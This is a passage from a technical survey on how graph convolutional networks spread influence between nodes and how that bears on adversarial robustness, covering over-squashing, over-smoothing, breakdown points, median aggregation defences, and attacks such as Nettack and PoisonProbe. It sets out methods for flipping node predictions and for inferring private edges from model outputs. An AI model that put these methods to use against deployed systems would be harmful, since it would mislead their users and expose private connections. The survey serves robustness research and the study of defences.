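$$I(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial h^{(k)}_{x,i}}{\partial h^{(0)}_{y,j}}\right|,$$

which adds up how strongly each number in the final vector of $x$ responds to a small change in each input feature of $y$. Dividing by the total over all nodes gives the influence distribution of $x$, the share of its sensitivity that each node accounts for. In the linear example, the influence score of $m$ on $t$ is 0.136 and its share is 0.125.

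Their Theorem 1 connects these shares to a random walk. The walk starts at $x$, and each step chooses with equal probability among the current node and its neighbours. For a $k$-layer GCN that takes a plain mean over a node and its neighbours, the influence distribution of $x$ equals, in expectation, the distribution of the walk's position after $k$ steps. A distant node where the walk rarely ends therefore has little influence on $x$.

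The proof first uses the chain rule to split the derivative into one term per walk of length $k$ between the two nodes. Each term is a product of the averaging weights $1/\tilde d$, the trained weight matrices, and zeros or ones that record whether each ReLU passes its value on. Xu and colleagues then assume that every path through the network is active with the same probability $\rho$. The expected derivative is then $\rho$, times the product of the weight matrices, times the probability that the random walk ends at $y$. The first two factors are the same for every $y$, so they cancel when the scores are turned into shares.

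The theorem relies heavily on this assumption, but in a trained network, whether a ReLU is on depends on the features, which differ systematically between topics. The proof also departs from the definition, because the score adds absolute values while the proof averages the derivative itself, where positive and negative terms can cancel. So the theorem describes average behaviour under idealised conditions and gives no guarantee for a particular node in a particular trained model. Xu and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat simplifying and compare heat maps of influence in trained GCNs with the matching random walks. The patterns look alike, but a visual match on a few nodes is modest evidence.

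In the linear model, replacing the plain mean with Kipf and Welling's weighting multiplies each random-walk probability by $\sqrt{\tilde d_x/\tilde d_y}$. A walk from $x$ to $y$ keeps the factor $1/\tilde d$ for each node in between, but the starting node's factor changes from $1/\tilde d_x$ to $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_x\tilde d_y}$. The two versions compare as follows for $t$ after two layers.

| Node | Random-walk probability | Share under Kipf and Welling's weights |
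|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0.389 | 0.358 |
| $a$ | 0.222 | 0.204 |
| $b$ | 0.278 | 0.313 |
| $m$ | 0.111 | 0.125 |

The correction favours nodes with few edges, here $b$ and $m$. The difference can be large on a graph with hubs, although Xu and colleagues describe it as small, especially when the degrees of $x$ and $y$ are close. If the walk is equally likely to reach a node with one edge and a node with 199, the GCN gives the first ten times the weight of the second, since $\sqrt{200/2}=10$. Accounts with hardly any connections, which are the easiest to create, therefore get the larger weight.

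### Dense cores and tree-like regions

The random walk also explains why the same number of layers can have very different effects across one graph. Xu and colleagues describe social and web networks as a densely connected core with tree-like communities around it, and illustrate this with part of the Google+ network. A walk that starts in the core soon covers almost the entire graph. One that starts in a tree-like community stays among a small fraction of the nodes for about five steps, then reaches the core and suddenly spreads.

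Inside a well-connected core, the walk becomes almost uniform after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a core of 1,000 nodes, each would then have about a thousandth of the influence on any other. Fewer nodes can reach a target in the tree-like part, and each has more influence on it. In the four-node chain, which is an extreme case, a node two hops away has an eighth of the influence. An attacker with a single node would seem to do better at the edge of the network, provided the node is close enough to the target.

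The random walk depends on the architecture. According to Xu and colleagues, GCNs with residual connections behave approximately like a lazy random walk, which is more likely to stay where it is at each step, so more of the influence remains near the starting node. Their own design, the jumping knowledge network, combines the outputs of all layers at the end. In the version that takes the maximum, the influence on a node is a mixture of walks of every length from 0 to $k$, and the mixture can differ between nodes. On Cora the best such network had six layers and scored 89.6%, against 88.2% for the two-layer GCN. The lead is small for an average over three random splits, but it shows that a model can reach six hops and still be accurate. An attacker could affect a given prediction from far more nodes in such a model than in a two-layer GCN.

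### Over-squashing

Theorem 1 concerns an average. Topping and colleagues give an upper limit instead. Suppose every feature is a single number and node $u$ is exactly $k$ hops from $t$. Then in a $k$-layer message-passing network that weights messages by $\hat A$,

$$\left|\frac{\partial h_t^{(k)}}{\partial x_u}\right|\le c^k\,(\hat A^k)_{tu},$$

where $c$ is the product of two constants that limit how steeply the message and update functions can respond to their inputs. In the linear example $c=1$, and the limit for $m$ is met exactly, at 0.136.

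The entry of $\hat A^k$ for two nodes $k$ hops apart usually shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. For a binary tree, Topping and colleagues give it as $\tfrac12\cdot3^{-(k-1)}$, which is 0.167 at two hops and 0.002 at six. The 3 is the degree of an inner node. Counting the self-connection, as $\hat A$ does, makes it 4, so the true decay is a little faster. Meanwhile, the number of nodes at distance $k$ doubles with every hop, and the network has to fit the information from all of them into one vector of fixed size. The resulting loss of distant information is usually called over-squashing. It differs from under-reaching, where the model has too few layers for the information to arrive at all.

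Features travel even less well across edges that act as bridges. Topping and colleagues assign each edge a curvature. If both ends have at least two edges and the edge lies on no triangle or four-cycle, the curvature is $2/d_i+2/d_j-2$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees of its ends. The edge $t$–$a$ has curvature 0, and an isolated bridge between two nodes with 100 edges each has curvature $-1.96$, close to the lowest possible value of $-2$. Under some further conditions, they prove that when an edge's curvature is close to that minimum, many nodes lie across the bridge, two hops from one end, and on average their features depend little on the features of that end.

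Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, object that "over-squashing" now covers two different problems. A topological bottleneck, such as a bridge, is a property of the graph. A computational bottleneck arises from message passing itself, which sends a node one message for every walk that leads to it. In the four-node graph, eight walks lead to $t$ with two layers and 21 with three. Either problem can occur without the other. A square grid has no bridge, yet the influence between opposite corners still decays with distance. A hub can have a computational bottleneck after a single layer because it has so many neighbours. An attacker who looks for bridges therefore won't find all the nodes that are hard to influence from afar.

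How far the decay protects a node depends on the constant as well as on the graph. Di Giovanni and colleagues extend the bound to vectors. After $k$ layers of width $p$, the total influence of $u$ on $t$ is at most

$$(c_\sigma wp)^k\,(S^k)_{tu}.$$

Here $w$ is the size of the largest trained weight, $c_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), and $S$ is the message-passing matrix. With 16 hidden units and a largest weight of 0.05, the first factor is $0.8^k$, so the limit falls even faster than it would from the graph alone. With a largest weight of 0.1, the factor is $1.6^k$, which offsets part of the decay. The same graph can therefore be consistent with weak or strong long-range influence, depending on the trained weights.

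Di Giovanni and colleagues tested the effect of width with an artificial task in which a GCN has to copy a label from one node to another at distance $r$, using exactly $r$ layers. On three kinds of graph, wider networks solved the task over longer distances. However, larger weights or widths make the entire network more sensitive, not only the pair of nodes where sensitivity is needed, and they warn that this can lead to overfitting. An attacker would also want greater sensitivity to every node in the receptive field, though Di Giovanni and colleagues don't study attacks.

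Most other remedies rewire the graph, adding edges to bring distant nodes closer. Researchers in this area treat insensitivity to distant nodes as a defect because some tasks need information from them. But a hostile node can also use the added edges to influence nodes that were previously distant.

### Over-smoothing

Repeated averaging also makes node embeddings more alike as the number of layers grows, which is called over-smoothing. In the linear model on a connected graph, the entry of $\hat A^k$ for nodes $u$ and $v$ approaches $\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$ divided by the sum of $\tilde d$ over all nodes as $k$ grows. In this limit, every row is a multiple of every other row, so all nodes have the same mixture of features and differ only in its overall size.

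To illustrate the process, let $b$ and $t$ contain "neuron" and $a$ and $m$ contain "theorem", as in the first section. The table gives the share of "neuron" in each node's mixture.

| Layers | $b$ | $t$ | $a$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| 2 | 85% | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| 10 | 53% | 51% | 49% | 47% |

After ten layers the four papers are nearly indistinguishable, but a classifier with a 50% threshold still labels all of them correctly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica make a similar argument, denying that over-smoothing alone explains why deep networks lose accuracy. In their view, accuracy depends on whether embeddings of different classes remain separable. Nodes of one class can draw together faster than the classes approach each other, and smoothing then helps. They give vanishing gradients and overfitting as other reasons deep networks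 fail.

They also question whether over-smoothing is universal. On Cora, with 50 random seeds, they tracked the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared differences between the embeddings of connected nodes. For a GCN, it collapsed towards zero with depth. Doubling the weight matrices made it explode, although scaling the embeddings should leave accuracy unchanged. When they divided the energy by the overall size of the embeddings, the GCN's curve was almost flat with or without the doubling. GIN's energy grew with depth from the start. Many of the studies that find a collapse used untrained networks, and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica cite earlier work in which the collapse disappeared once the weights could adapt. The linear calculation above is correct for its model, but a poor basis for predictions about a trained network with a few layers.

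### Does weak influence protect a node?

In the linear example with all features at +1, the three nodes other than $m$ contribute 0.951 to the output for $t$. Changing the feature of $m$ from +1 to −1 lowers the output from 1.087 to 0.815, so the prediction stays positive. Changing it to anything below −7 makes the output negative. For $b$, which has a larger weight, the threshold is −2.2. An attacker must therefore change the feature of a low-weight node more to flip the prediction, but if features can take any value, every node with a nonzero weight can flip it in this model.

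If the hidden layer has a single unit with ReLU, $m$ can lower the value at $a$ only to zero, so the output for $t$ cannot fall below 0.729 however negative the feature of $m$ becomes. A second hidden unit whose weights have the opposite signs removes this protection, because it passes on exactly what the first one blocks, and the threshold is again −7. A GCN with 16 hidden units may well contain such pairs.

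The other complication is that an influence score describes only small changes. Suppose a hidden unit at $a$ has a value of −0.5 before ReLU. The derivative through this unit is zero, so small changes at $m$ don't affect $t$ through it. But $m$ enters that value with a weight of 0.408, so a change larger than 1.22 in the right direction switches the unit on. A node inside the receptive field may therefore still be able to affect $t$ when its derivative is zero, whereas a node outside the field can't.

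Each entry in a bag-of-words feature vector is 0 or 1, so an attacker has to compensate for distance by changing more words rather than by choosing a larger number. In the linear model, flipping a word at $m$ shifts the output for $t$ by 40% as much as flipping the same word at $b$, so matching one flip at $b$ takes 2.5 flips at $m$. The budget of Zügner and colleagues counts every flip equally wherever it occurs, so the more distant attack uses 2.5 times as much of it. Whether the attack still fits depends on the size of the budget and on how close $t$ already is to the decision boundary. An attacker with several nodes can also divide the flips among them, since their contributions add in the linear model.

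Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, give a general form of this trade-off. They define a model's vulnerability as the probability that a change within budget $\epsilon$ moves its output by more than a tolerance $\sigma$. For feature attacks on a GCN with $L$ layers, they prove that this probability is at most

$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon\,\hat w_G}{\sigma}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_\infty,$$

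where $\hat w_G$ is the largest total weight of the walks of $L-1$ steps that start at any one node. The bound rises in proportion to the budget, so a tenfold reduction in the walk weights no longer helps once the attacker may make changes ten times as large. It remains an upper limit. A low value shows that attacks rarely succeed, but a high one does not show that they do, and any value above 1 is uninformative for a probability. It also describes the graph as a whole and does not single out a pair of nodes such as $t$ and $m$. Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that sparse graphs tend to be more robust to feature attacks, since they offer fewer walks for a change to follow.

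Extra depth can even remove the protection that distance gives. In the example of the "neuron" and "theorem" papers, suppose the classifier chooses the word with the larger total. With two layers, $t$ has a margin of 0.371 in favour of "neuron", and $m$ would have to increase its "theorem" feature by 2.7 to overturn the prediction. With ten layers, the margin shrinks to 0.028 while the weight of $m$ grows to 0.236, so an increase of 0.12 is enough. Multiplying all the trained weights by a constant does not change these thresholds, because it scales the margin and the attack's effect equally. A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate on a smoothed graph with almost no margin. This calculation uses four nodes and a linear model, and a trained network need not smooth so thoroughly. Still, a deep model's weak dependence on each distant node is not evidence of robustness unless the margin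 is also checked. How often attacks from different distances succeed in real networks has to be measured by experiment.

### Influence can reveal private edges

The limited reach of influence also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who can vary one node's features and observe how other predictions change learns something about which nodes are connected. In the two-layer linear example, the three connected pairs have weights of 0.222, 0.340 and 0.340, while the unconnected pairs have 0.136, 0.136 and 0, so ranking the pairs by influence recovers every edge. Wu, Long and colleagues showed that this works on trained GCNs whose edges the observer cannot see. They tested it on two networks of Twitch users and a set of protein networks. When they had a good estimate of the number of edges, 72% to 90% of the pairs they identified were real edges, and they found 78% to 92% of all the edges among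 the nodes they sampled. Song, Kabir and Mehnaz argue in *GNNBleed* (2023) that such results overstate how well the method works, because most randomly chosen pairs are far apart and easy to rule out. It is harder to tell neighbours from nodes that are merely close. Their own attacks attempt this with access to only some of the nodes, and they report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of at least 0.8 on graphs that do not change during the attack.

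## Why one neighbour can move the average

In the linear examples so far, any node with a nonzero weight could reverse the prediction for $t$ if its feature was extreme enough. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) use this property in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* to explain why attacks on edges succeed. A new edge adds a vector to those a node aggregates, and a weighted mean puts no limit on how far that vector can move the result. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) had already hypothesised the same cause in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*.

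Suppose $t$ takes a plain average of its own feature and those of $a$ and $b$, all equal to 1, and an attacker connects $t$ to a node whose feature is −4. The mean of 1, 1, 1 and −4 is −0.25, so the predicted class changes even though three of the four inputs are evidence for the old one. Replacing −4 with −4,000 moves the mean to −999.25, but the median is 1 in both cases.

### The breakdown point

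Robust statistics measures this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push a summary arbitrarily far. Let $\mathcal N$ be the $n$ values that a node aggregates, counting its own, and let an attacker add a set $\tilde{\mathcal N}$ of $m$ more. For an aggregation function $f$, Chen and colleagues define the breakdown point as

$$\epsilon(f,\mathcal N)=\min_{m\ge 1}\left\{\frac{m}{n+m}:\ \sup_{|\tilde{\mathcal N}|=m}\left|f(\mathcal N\cup\tilde{\mathcal N})-f(\mathcal N)\right|=\infty\right\}.$$

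The definition uses single numbers because a GCN averages each position of the vectors separately.

For the mean, let $S$ be the sum of the clean values. Adding one value $z$ gives $(S+z)/(n+1)$, which grows without limit as $z$ does. So $m=1$ is enough, and the breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$, the lowest value the definition allows. The same holds for the unequal weights of a GCN, since they are all positive and a positive multiple of $z$ also grows without limit.

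For the median, suppose the attacker adds fewer than $n$ values, all extremely low. They come first in sorted order, but the middle of the list is still among the clean values, so the median stays between the smallest and largest clean values. With $m=n$, the median is halfway between the highest bad value and the lowest clean one, and the attacker can move it anywhere. The breakdown point is therefore $n/2n=1/2$. Chen and colleagues argue that no aggregation can do better, because once the bad values outnumber the clean ones, there is no way to tell which are which.

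The trimmed mean sorts its $n$ inputs, discards the lowest $\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor$ and the highest $\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor$, and averages the rest. An attacker needs more bad values than it discards at one end to break it, so its breakdown point is $(\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1)/n$. With $\alpha=0.25$, it discards the −4 and one of the 1s in the example and returns 1. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=0.45$, which discards so many values that the result equals the median for up to ten inputs. Papers in their version of Cora have about four neighbours on average, so the trimmed mean and the median give the same result for most of them.

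A median that stays within the clean range can still give the wrong class. If the clean inputs are 1, 1 and −1, two added values of −4 move the median from 1 to −1, although they are only two of the five inputs.

### Trying every edge at every node

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, kept its weights fixed, and tried every possible change to one edge at every node. Their version of Cora has 2,485 nodes, so each target has 2,484 possible changes, one for each other node. Trying them all is certain to find the most damaging one, which practical attacks such as Zügner and colleagues' Nettack may miss because they search with a surrogate model.

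| Network | Prediction changed by one added edge | By one deleted edge | By either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% | 79.57% |
| Citeseer | 84.66% | 13.77% | 84.66% |

On Cora, one edge was enough even for a paper with degree 12 whose entire two-hop neighbourhood shared its label.

These figures give the share of nodes for which at least one damaging edge exists. They do not show that a typical edge does damage. Finding the worst edge this way also requires full access to the model. The test used all nodes as targets, apparently including those the model already misclassified. In a later experiment in the same paper, the GCN misclassified about 29% of test nodes on Citeseer, so some of the changed predictions may already have been wrong.

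The rates are much lower under other conditions. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, seven attacks that could each change only one edge at test time altered the predictions for 13% to 32% of the targets on Cora. None of the attacks tries every edge, and every target was a node that the model classified correctly. A fifth of the targets were the nodes with the highest degree, and another fifth were those with the most clear-cut predictions. Weaker searches and harder targets could both explain the lower rates.

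### Why adding an edge does more than deleting one

Chen and colleagues use the breakdown point to explain the difference between adding and deleting an edge. Deleting an edge removes an existing value, and the plain mean of the remaining values stays within their range, whereas adding an edge can bring in a value far outside that range.

An attacker also has more options when adding edges. For an average paper in Cora, the attacker can add about 2,480 edges but delete only four. The worst of 2,480 values will usually be more extreme than the worst of four, even if they all lie in a narrow range. The test cannot separate this reason from the first.

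*GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper by several of the same researchers, points out that deleting edges can do only limited damage. An attacker who deletes all of a target paper's edges reduces the GCN, at worst, to an ordinary network that classifies the target from its own words. *GUARD* describes the resulting loss of accuracy as slight, but in Kipf and Welling's test on Cora it was about 26 points.

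In both networks, whenever a deletion could flip a node, some addition could too. Chen and colleagues infer that a node that withstands every addition will withstand every deletion, but this need not hold on other graphs. Suppose $t$ has a feature of −0.5, every other node has a feature of 1, and $t$ has one neighbour. The mean at $t$ is 0.25. Any new edge raises it, while deleting the only edge lowers it to −0.5 and changes the class.

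### Replacing the mean

If a GCN is vulnerable because it aggregates with the mean, a different aggregation should make it more resistant to attacks. Chen and colleagues built one version with the median and one with the trimmed mean, and ran Nettack against them at test time on 1,000 random test papers per network, with budgets of one to five changes. Their score multiplies the accuracy at each budget by the budget and adds up the results, so its maximum is 15. For the attacked graphs, the table shows this score divided by 15, as a percentage, which is an average accuracy that gives larger budgets more weight.

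| Network | Clean: GCN | Clean: median | Direct attack: GCN | Direct attack: median | Indirect attack: GCN | Indirect attack: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.6 | 87.0 | 14 | 31 | 63 | 77 |
| Cora-ML | 86.0 | 86.1 | 20 | 38 | 67 | 77 |
| Citeseer | 71.2 | 72.4 | 13 | 24 | 52 | 63 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 | 86.0 | 8 | 25 | 61 | 79 |

The trimmed mean's accuracy was within three points of the median's in every column. Neither lost more than half a point of accuracy on clean graphs. Under direct attack, the median roughly doubled the GCN's accuracy, and tripled it on Pubmed, but most predictions were still wrong.

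An indirect attack adds nothing to the target's own inputs. Chen and colleagues describe its effect as a cascade that starts with a distorted neighbour, and the median's better results under indirect attack fit that account. The median was not always the best model, however. SimPGCN, which balances a node's features against the graph structure, did better on Pubmed, reaching 83%.

The experiment supports the explanation but does not show that the mean alone is the cause. Chen and colleagues' median and trimmed mean also drop the degree weights of a GCN, and the comparison does not include a GCN with an unweighted mean. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing the extra weight that a GCN gives to nodes with few edges. Nettack also plans its changes on a surrogate model that resembles a GCN, which gives the median version an advantage. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*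 (2023) tested each defence with attacks designed against it and found that a softened form of the median still beat the GCN, but lost accuracy rapidly as the attack budget grew.

In the *GUARD* experiments, Li and colleagues let the attacker make as many changes as the target had edges. Across five attacks on Cora, the median version classified 31% to 42% of the targets correctly, compared with 9% to 15% for the GCN. A target with $d$ edges starts with $d+1$ inputs, so an attacker limited to $d$ changes at the target cannot supply half of them. The median therefore never reached its breakdown point, but the model using it still misclassified more than half of the targets.

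### Bounded features, learned weights and margins

The definition of the breakdown point allows a bad input to take any value. Geisler and colleagues note that added edges are more limited, because an attacker can only connect the target to nodes that exist or could plausibly exist. Chen and colleagues concede that no real node has an infinite value, but reply that one with a rather different value is enough. In an example Geisler and colleagues give from a trained model, the weighted mean at one node left the region spanned by its clean inputs once about a quarter of the inputs were adversarial.

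Whether one added neighbour can change the class depends on the range of the inputs. If every feature is 1 or −1, the worst neighbour an attacker can add to $t$ makes the inputs 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, so the class does not change. With two-valued inputs and equal weights, the mean and the median always have the same sign, because both follow the majority. The median only helps when some inputs are much larger in magnitude than others.

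Word features are 0 or 1, but the trained weights can turn them into inputs of very different sizes. A paper with many words that strongly indicate one topic may get a score for that topic several times as high as a typical paper's. Let $M$ be the amount by which the $n$ clean inputs favour the predicted class over a rival, on average, and let $B$ be the most that any available node favours the rival. After $m$ such additions, the plain mean is

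$$\frac{nM-mB}{n+m},$$

so the prediction changes once $m/n>M/B$. The breakdown point describes the limit where $B$ is infinite and any share is enough. With $M=1$ and $B=4$, one addition is enough for the three inputs of $t$, while a node with 12 inputs takes four. If the 12 inputs favour the predicted class by only 0.2 on average, one is enough again.

The corresponding quantity in a trained model is the classification margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) found that a node's margin and degree are both closely related to how likely an attack on it is to succeed. According to *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024), nodes that withstand more edge changes also tend to be classified more accurately and confidently.

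In a GCN, the added node's degree also matters. If a new edge joins $t$ to a node that had no edges before, that node's feature must be below −2.5 to make the one-layer output negative. If the node already had 99 edges, the threshold is −17.9. *GUARD* derives the general form for a one-layer GCN and ranks possible new neighbours by how strongly their scores favour other classes over the target's class, divided by the square root of their degree. The attacks run in the paper repeatedly chose the same nodes for different targets. On Cora, 50 nodes accounted for nearly 90% of the choices, and most of the frequently chosen nodes had at most two edges. This fits the idea that attacks rely on outliers, since the choices would probably be more varied if any paper on another topic worked equally well.

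The breakdown point also cannot explain differences between models that share its lowest possible value. One extreme input can move the mean in GraphSAGE and the sum in GIN, just as it can in a GCN. Yet when the models were retrained on graphs altered by Nettack in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, GraphSAGE misclassified 48% of its targets on average, compared with 53% to 57% for the other undefended models. This may be because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors.

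### How a node's degree matters

By the rule $m/n>M/B$, a node with more neighbours needs more hostile ones to change its prediction, because each neighbour has a smaller share of the mean. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this, including earlier findings by Zügner and colleagues for Nettack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, the attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets on three citation networks. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which connects fake nodes to its targets, was also less successful when the target had many edges. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* estimated the smallest number of edge changes that flips each node's prediction and found that it rises with degree, although many nodes needed fewer changes than half their number of neighbours.

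The breakdown point is 0.25 for $t$, which has three inputs, and about 0.01 for a node with 99 neighbours. Both figures correspond to one bad input, and the second is lower only because that node has more inputs. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the better-connected node is more fragile.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested the effect of a neighbour's share of the average more directly by setting the number of changes in proportion to the target's degree. One change to nodes with one edge flipped the same fraction of targets as five changes to nodes with five edges. The second group needed more changes, so a single neighbour's effect must be limited.

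Low degree makes a node easier to flip only if the attacker chooses the new neighbour well. Under a weaker attack in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), at least half of the single-edge nodes in Cora-ML kept their predicted class through more than ten changes.

A node with more neighbours is more likely to receive a misleading message. If each neighbour independently has a 5% chance of being misleading, a node with two neighbours has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one misleading message, and a node with 20 has about a 64% chance. The expected share of misleading messages is 5% in both cases, so averaging works well as long as most neighbours are informative.

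In multi-label graphs, where a node can have several labels at once, this condition often fails. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLGIB* that neighbours in such graphs typically share a few labels and differ in many others, so much of the information a node receives is irrelevant to it. On Delve, a large multi-label graph, the models ranked the correct labels less well and made more errors on individual labels as degree increased. This test involved no attacker, and high-degree nodes may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as having more labels. In the citation networks, where most neighbours share the target's only label, additional neighbours mostly dilute a hostile one, but they also give an indirect attack more nodes it can use to reach the target.

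## Changing the features of a nearby or distant node

An attacker who cannot add edges can still change the features of nodes that are already in the graph. In the two-layer linear model of the four-node graph, every feature starts at +1 and the output for $t$ is 1.087. If node $u$ has weight $w_u$ in that output, lowering its feature to $x$ flips the class of $t$ once

$$x<1-\frac{1.087}{w_u}.$$

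| Node changed | Hops from $t$ | Edges | Weight | Feature must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 2 | 0.389 | −1.8 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.340 | −2.2 |
| $a$ | 1 | 2 | 0.222 | −3.9 |
| $m$ | 2 | 1 | 0.136 | −7.0 |

The required feature change grows with a node's distance from $t$ and with its degree. Nodes $a$ and $b$ are both neighbours of $t$, but $a$ has to change more because it has an extra edge. The degree of a node along the path to $t$ has an even larger effect. If $a$ had 98 more neighbours, each with one edge and a feature of +1, the threshold for $m$ would drop from −7.0 to about −257.

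Whether any of these attacks is possible depends on the values a feature may take. If features must stay between −1 and 1, changing a single node cannot flip $t$, even if that node is $t$ itself. Setting both $a$ and $b$ to −1 is just enough to flip it, with an output of −0.037. Published feature attacks differ widely in the values they allow, which accounts for much of the difference between their results.

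### PoisonProbe

*Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Takahashi, 2020) presents PoisonProbe, which alters the features of one node so that a GCN assigns another node a class the attacker chooses. The attack takes place at test time, despite its name. The attacker needs access to the model itself because the search uses its gradients.

Let $v$ be the node the attacker alters, $x_v$ its original features, $x'_v$ its new ones and $c$ the chosen class. PoisonProbe looks for the $x'_v$ that minimises

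$$\lVert x_v-x'_v\rVert_2+\lambda\left(\max_{i\neq c}Z_{t,i}-Z_{t,c}\right)_+ ,$$

where $Z_{t,i}$ is the score of class $i$ at the target before the softmax, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the size of the change. The second is the amount by which class $c$ trails the leading class, and it disappears once $c$ leads. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much success counts against size.

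The attack keeps every feature between 0 and 1 by writing it as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$ and adjusting $w$, which can take any value. For each $\lambda$, it takes up to 1,000 gradient steps. If any step succeeds, the attack lowers $\lambda$, which puts more weight on keeping the change small; otherwise it raises $\lambda$. After trying nine values of $\lambda$, it returns the smallest successful change it found, though a smaller one may exist.

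The word features in the data are 0 or 1, but PoisonProbe may leave them at fractions, which no real paper could have. This helps it a great deal. A change of size 1 can be one flipped word, or it can be a change of 0.026 in each of the 1,433 words in Cora's vocabulary. The second adds up to 38 words' worth of change, and would count as 38 under the budget used by Zügner and colleagues. In a linear model where every word mattered equally, it would also shift the output 38 times as far as the single flip.

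### How often it succeeded

Takahashi ran PoisonProbe on two citation networks, training on 10% of the nodes and validating on another 10%. He calls the first Cora-ML, though its 2,708 nodes and 1,433 features match those of Kipf and Welling's Cora. For each case he drew 200 random triples of a target, a class and a node to alter.

| Layers in the GCN | Hops from target | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
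| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 6% |
| 4 | 4 | 17% | 64% |

Attacks succeed only from within the model's receptive field, with one exception for each of the shallower models on Citeseer. Within the field, they are less likely to succeed the farther the attacker is from the target. The table can't separate the effect of distance from that of depth, because Takahashi did not attack the three- and four-layer models from one or two hops away.

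Attacks from farther away also needed larger changes. On Cora-ML, more than 90% of attacks from one hop away succeeded with a change smaller than 1, compared with around 40% of attacks from two hops away. On Citeseer, the figures were more than 95% and around 80%.

For comparison, Nettack, restricted to a single neighbour of the target, succeeded in 68% of cases on Cora-ML and 55% on Citeseer. It flips whole features one at a time, and in this test it stopped when another flip no longer helped. PoisonProbe adjusts all features together, so part of its lead over Nettack comes from having more freedom in how it changes them.

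### Choosing the best node to alter

When several nodes are two hops from the target, PoisonProbe ranks them by a score called poisoning efficiency. Let $\operatorname{anc}(v)$ be the neighbours of $v$ that are one hop closer to the target, and $d_\eta$ the degree of node $\eta$. For a node $m$ hops away, with $m>1$, the score is

$$\phi^{(m)}(v)=\sum_{\eta\in \operatorname{anc}(v)}\frac{1}{d_\eta}\,\phi^{(m-1)}(\eta),\qquad \phi^{(1)}=1.$$

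The score is high when the nodes along the shortest paths have few edges, and parallel paths add to it. In the example, node $m$ has a score of 1/2 because the only path goes through $a$, which has two edges. If $a$ had 100 edges, the score would be 1/100. If $m$ also had an edge to $b$, and $a$ and $b$ had two edges each, the score would be 1.

At two hops this is close to the exact weight in the linear model, which is

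$$(\hat A^2)_{tv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\tilde d_v}}\sum_{\eta\in \operatorname{anc}(v)}\frac{1}{\tilde d_\eta}.$$

The score leaves out the degree of $v$ itself. A node with a single edge has five times the weight of a node with 49 edges behind the same neighbour, but both get the same score. The score also rates all direct neighbours of the target equally, although $b$ and $a$ in the example have thresholds of −2.2 and −3.9.

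Even so, the ranking worked well. For 200 targets in each network, Takahashi attacked from one two-hop node per distinct score and checked which node needed the smallest change. It was the top-ranked node in 85% of cases on Cora-ML and 90% on Citeseer. A high rate is easier to reach when a target's two-hop nodes have only a few distinct scores, and he doesn't report how many they usually had.

| Two-hop nodes altered | Cora-ML: success | Mean change | Other nodes affected | Citeseer: success | Mean change | Other nodes affected |
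|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 99.0% | 4.8 | 12.0 | 100% | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Two highest | 98.5% | 4.2 | 12.9 | 99.5% | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Three highest | 98.0% | 18.0 | 19.1 | 99.5% | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| Lowest score | 89.5% | 44.7 | 23.1 | 97.0% | 48.3 | 12.9 |

Picking the best node raised the success rate on Cora-ML from 92% to 99%, almost as high as for a direct neighbour. Being allowed to alter more nodes should never make an attack harder, since the attacker could leave the extra ones unchanged. The slight fall in success with more nodes is probably due to an imperfect search or a different sample of targets, as one percentage point is two attacks out of 200.

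### Side effects on other nodes

A change made to flip one target also affects every other node within reach of the altered node. In the example, if the attacker lowers $m$'s feature until $t$ flips at −7.0, $m$ has already flipped at −1.1 and $a$ at −2.2. Attacking from further away requires a larger change, which affects the nodes close to the altered one most.

Takahashi counted how many nodes besides the target changed prediction on Cora-ML when the altered node was chosen at random. The median was 4 and the mean 11.3 when the altered node was one hop from the target, and 13.5 and 22.2 when it was two hops away. The means are well above the medians because some attacks affected very many nodes. Changing fewer nodes would help an attacker stay hidden, so Takahashi added a penalty to the objective for every other node whose class changes. The penalty lowered the mean only to 9.3 at one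 hop and 22.1 at two. Choosing the best-scoring node instead of a random one reduced the two-hop mean more, to 12.0.

### Two results that don't fit the method

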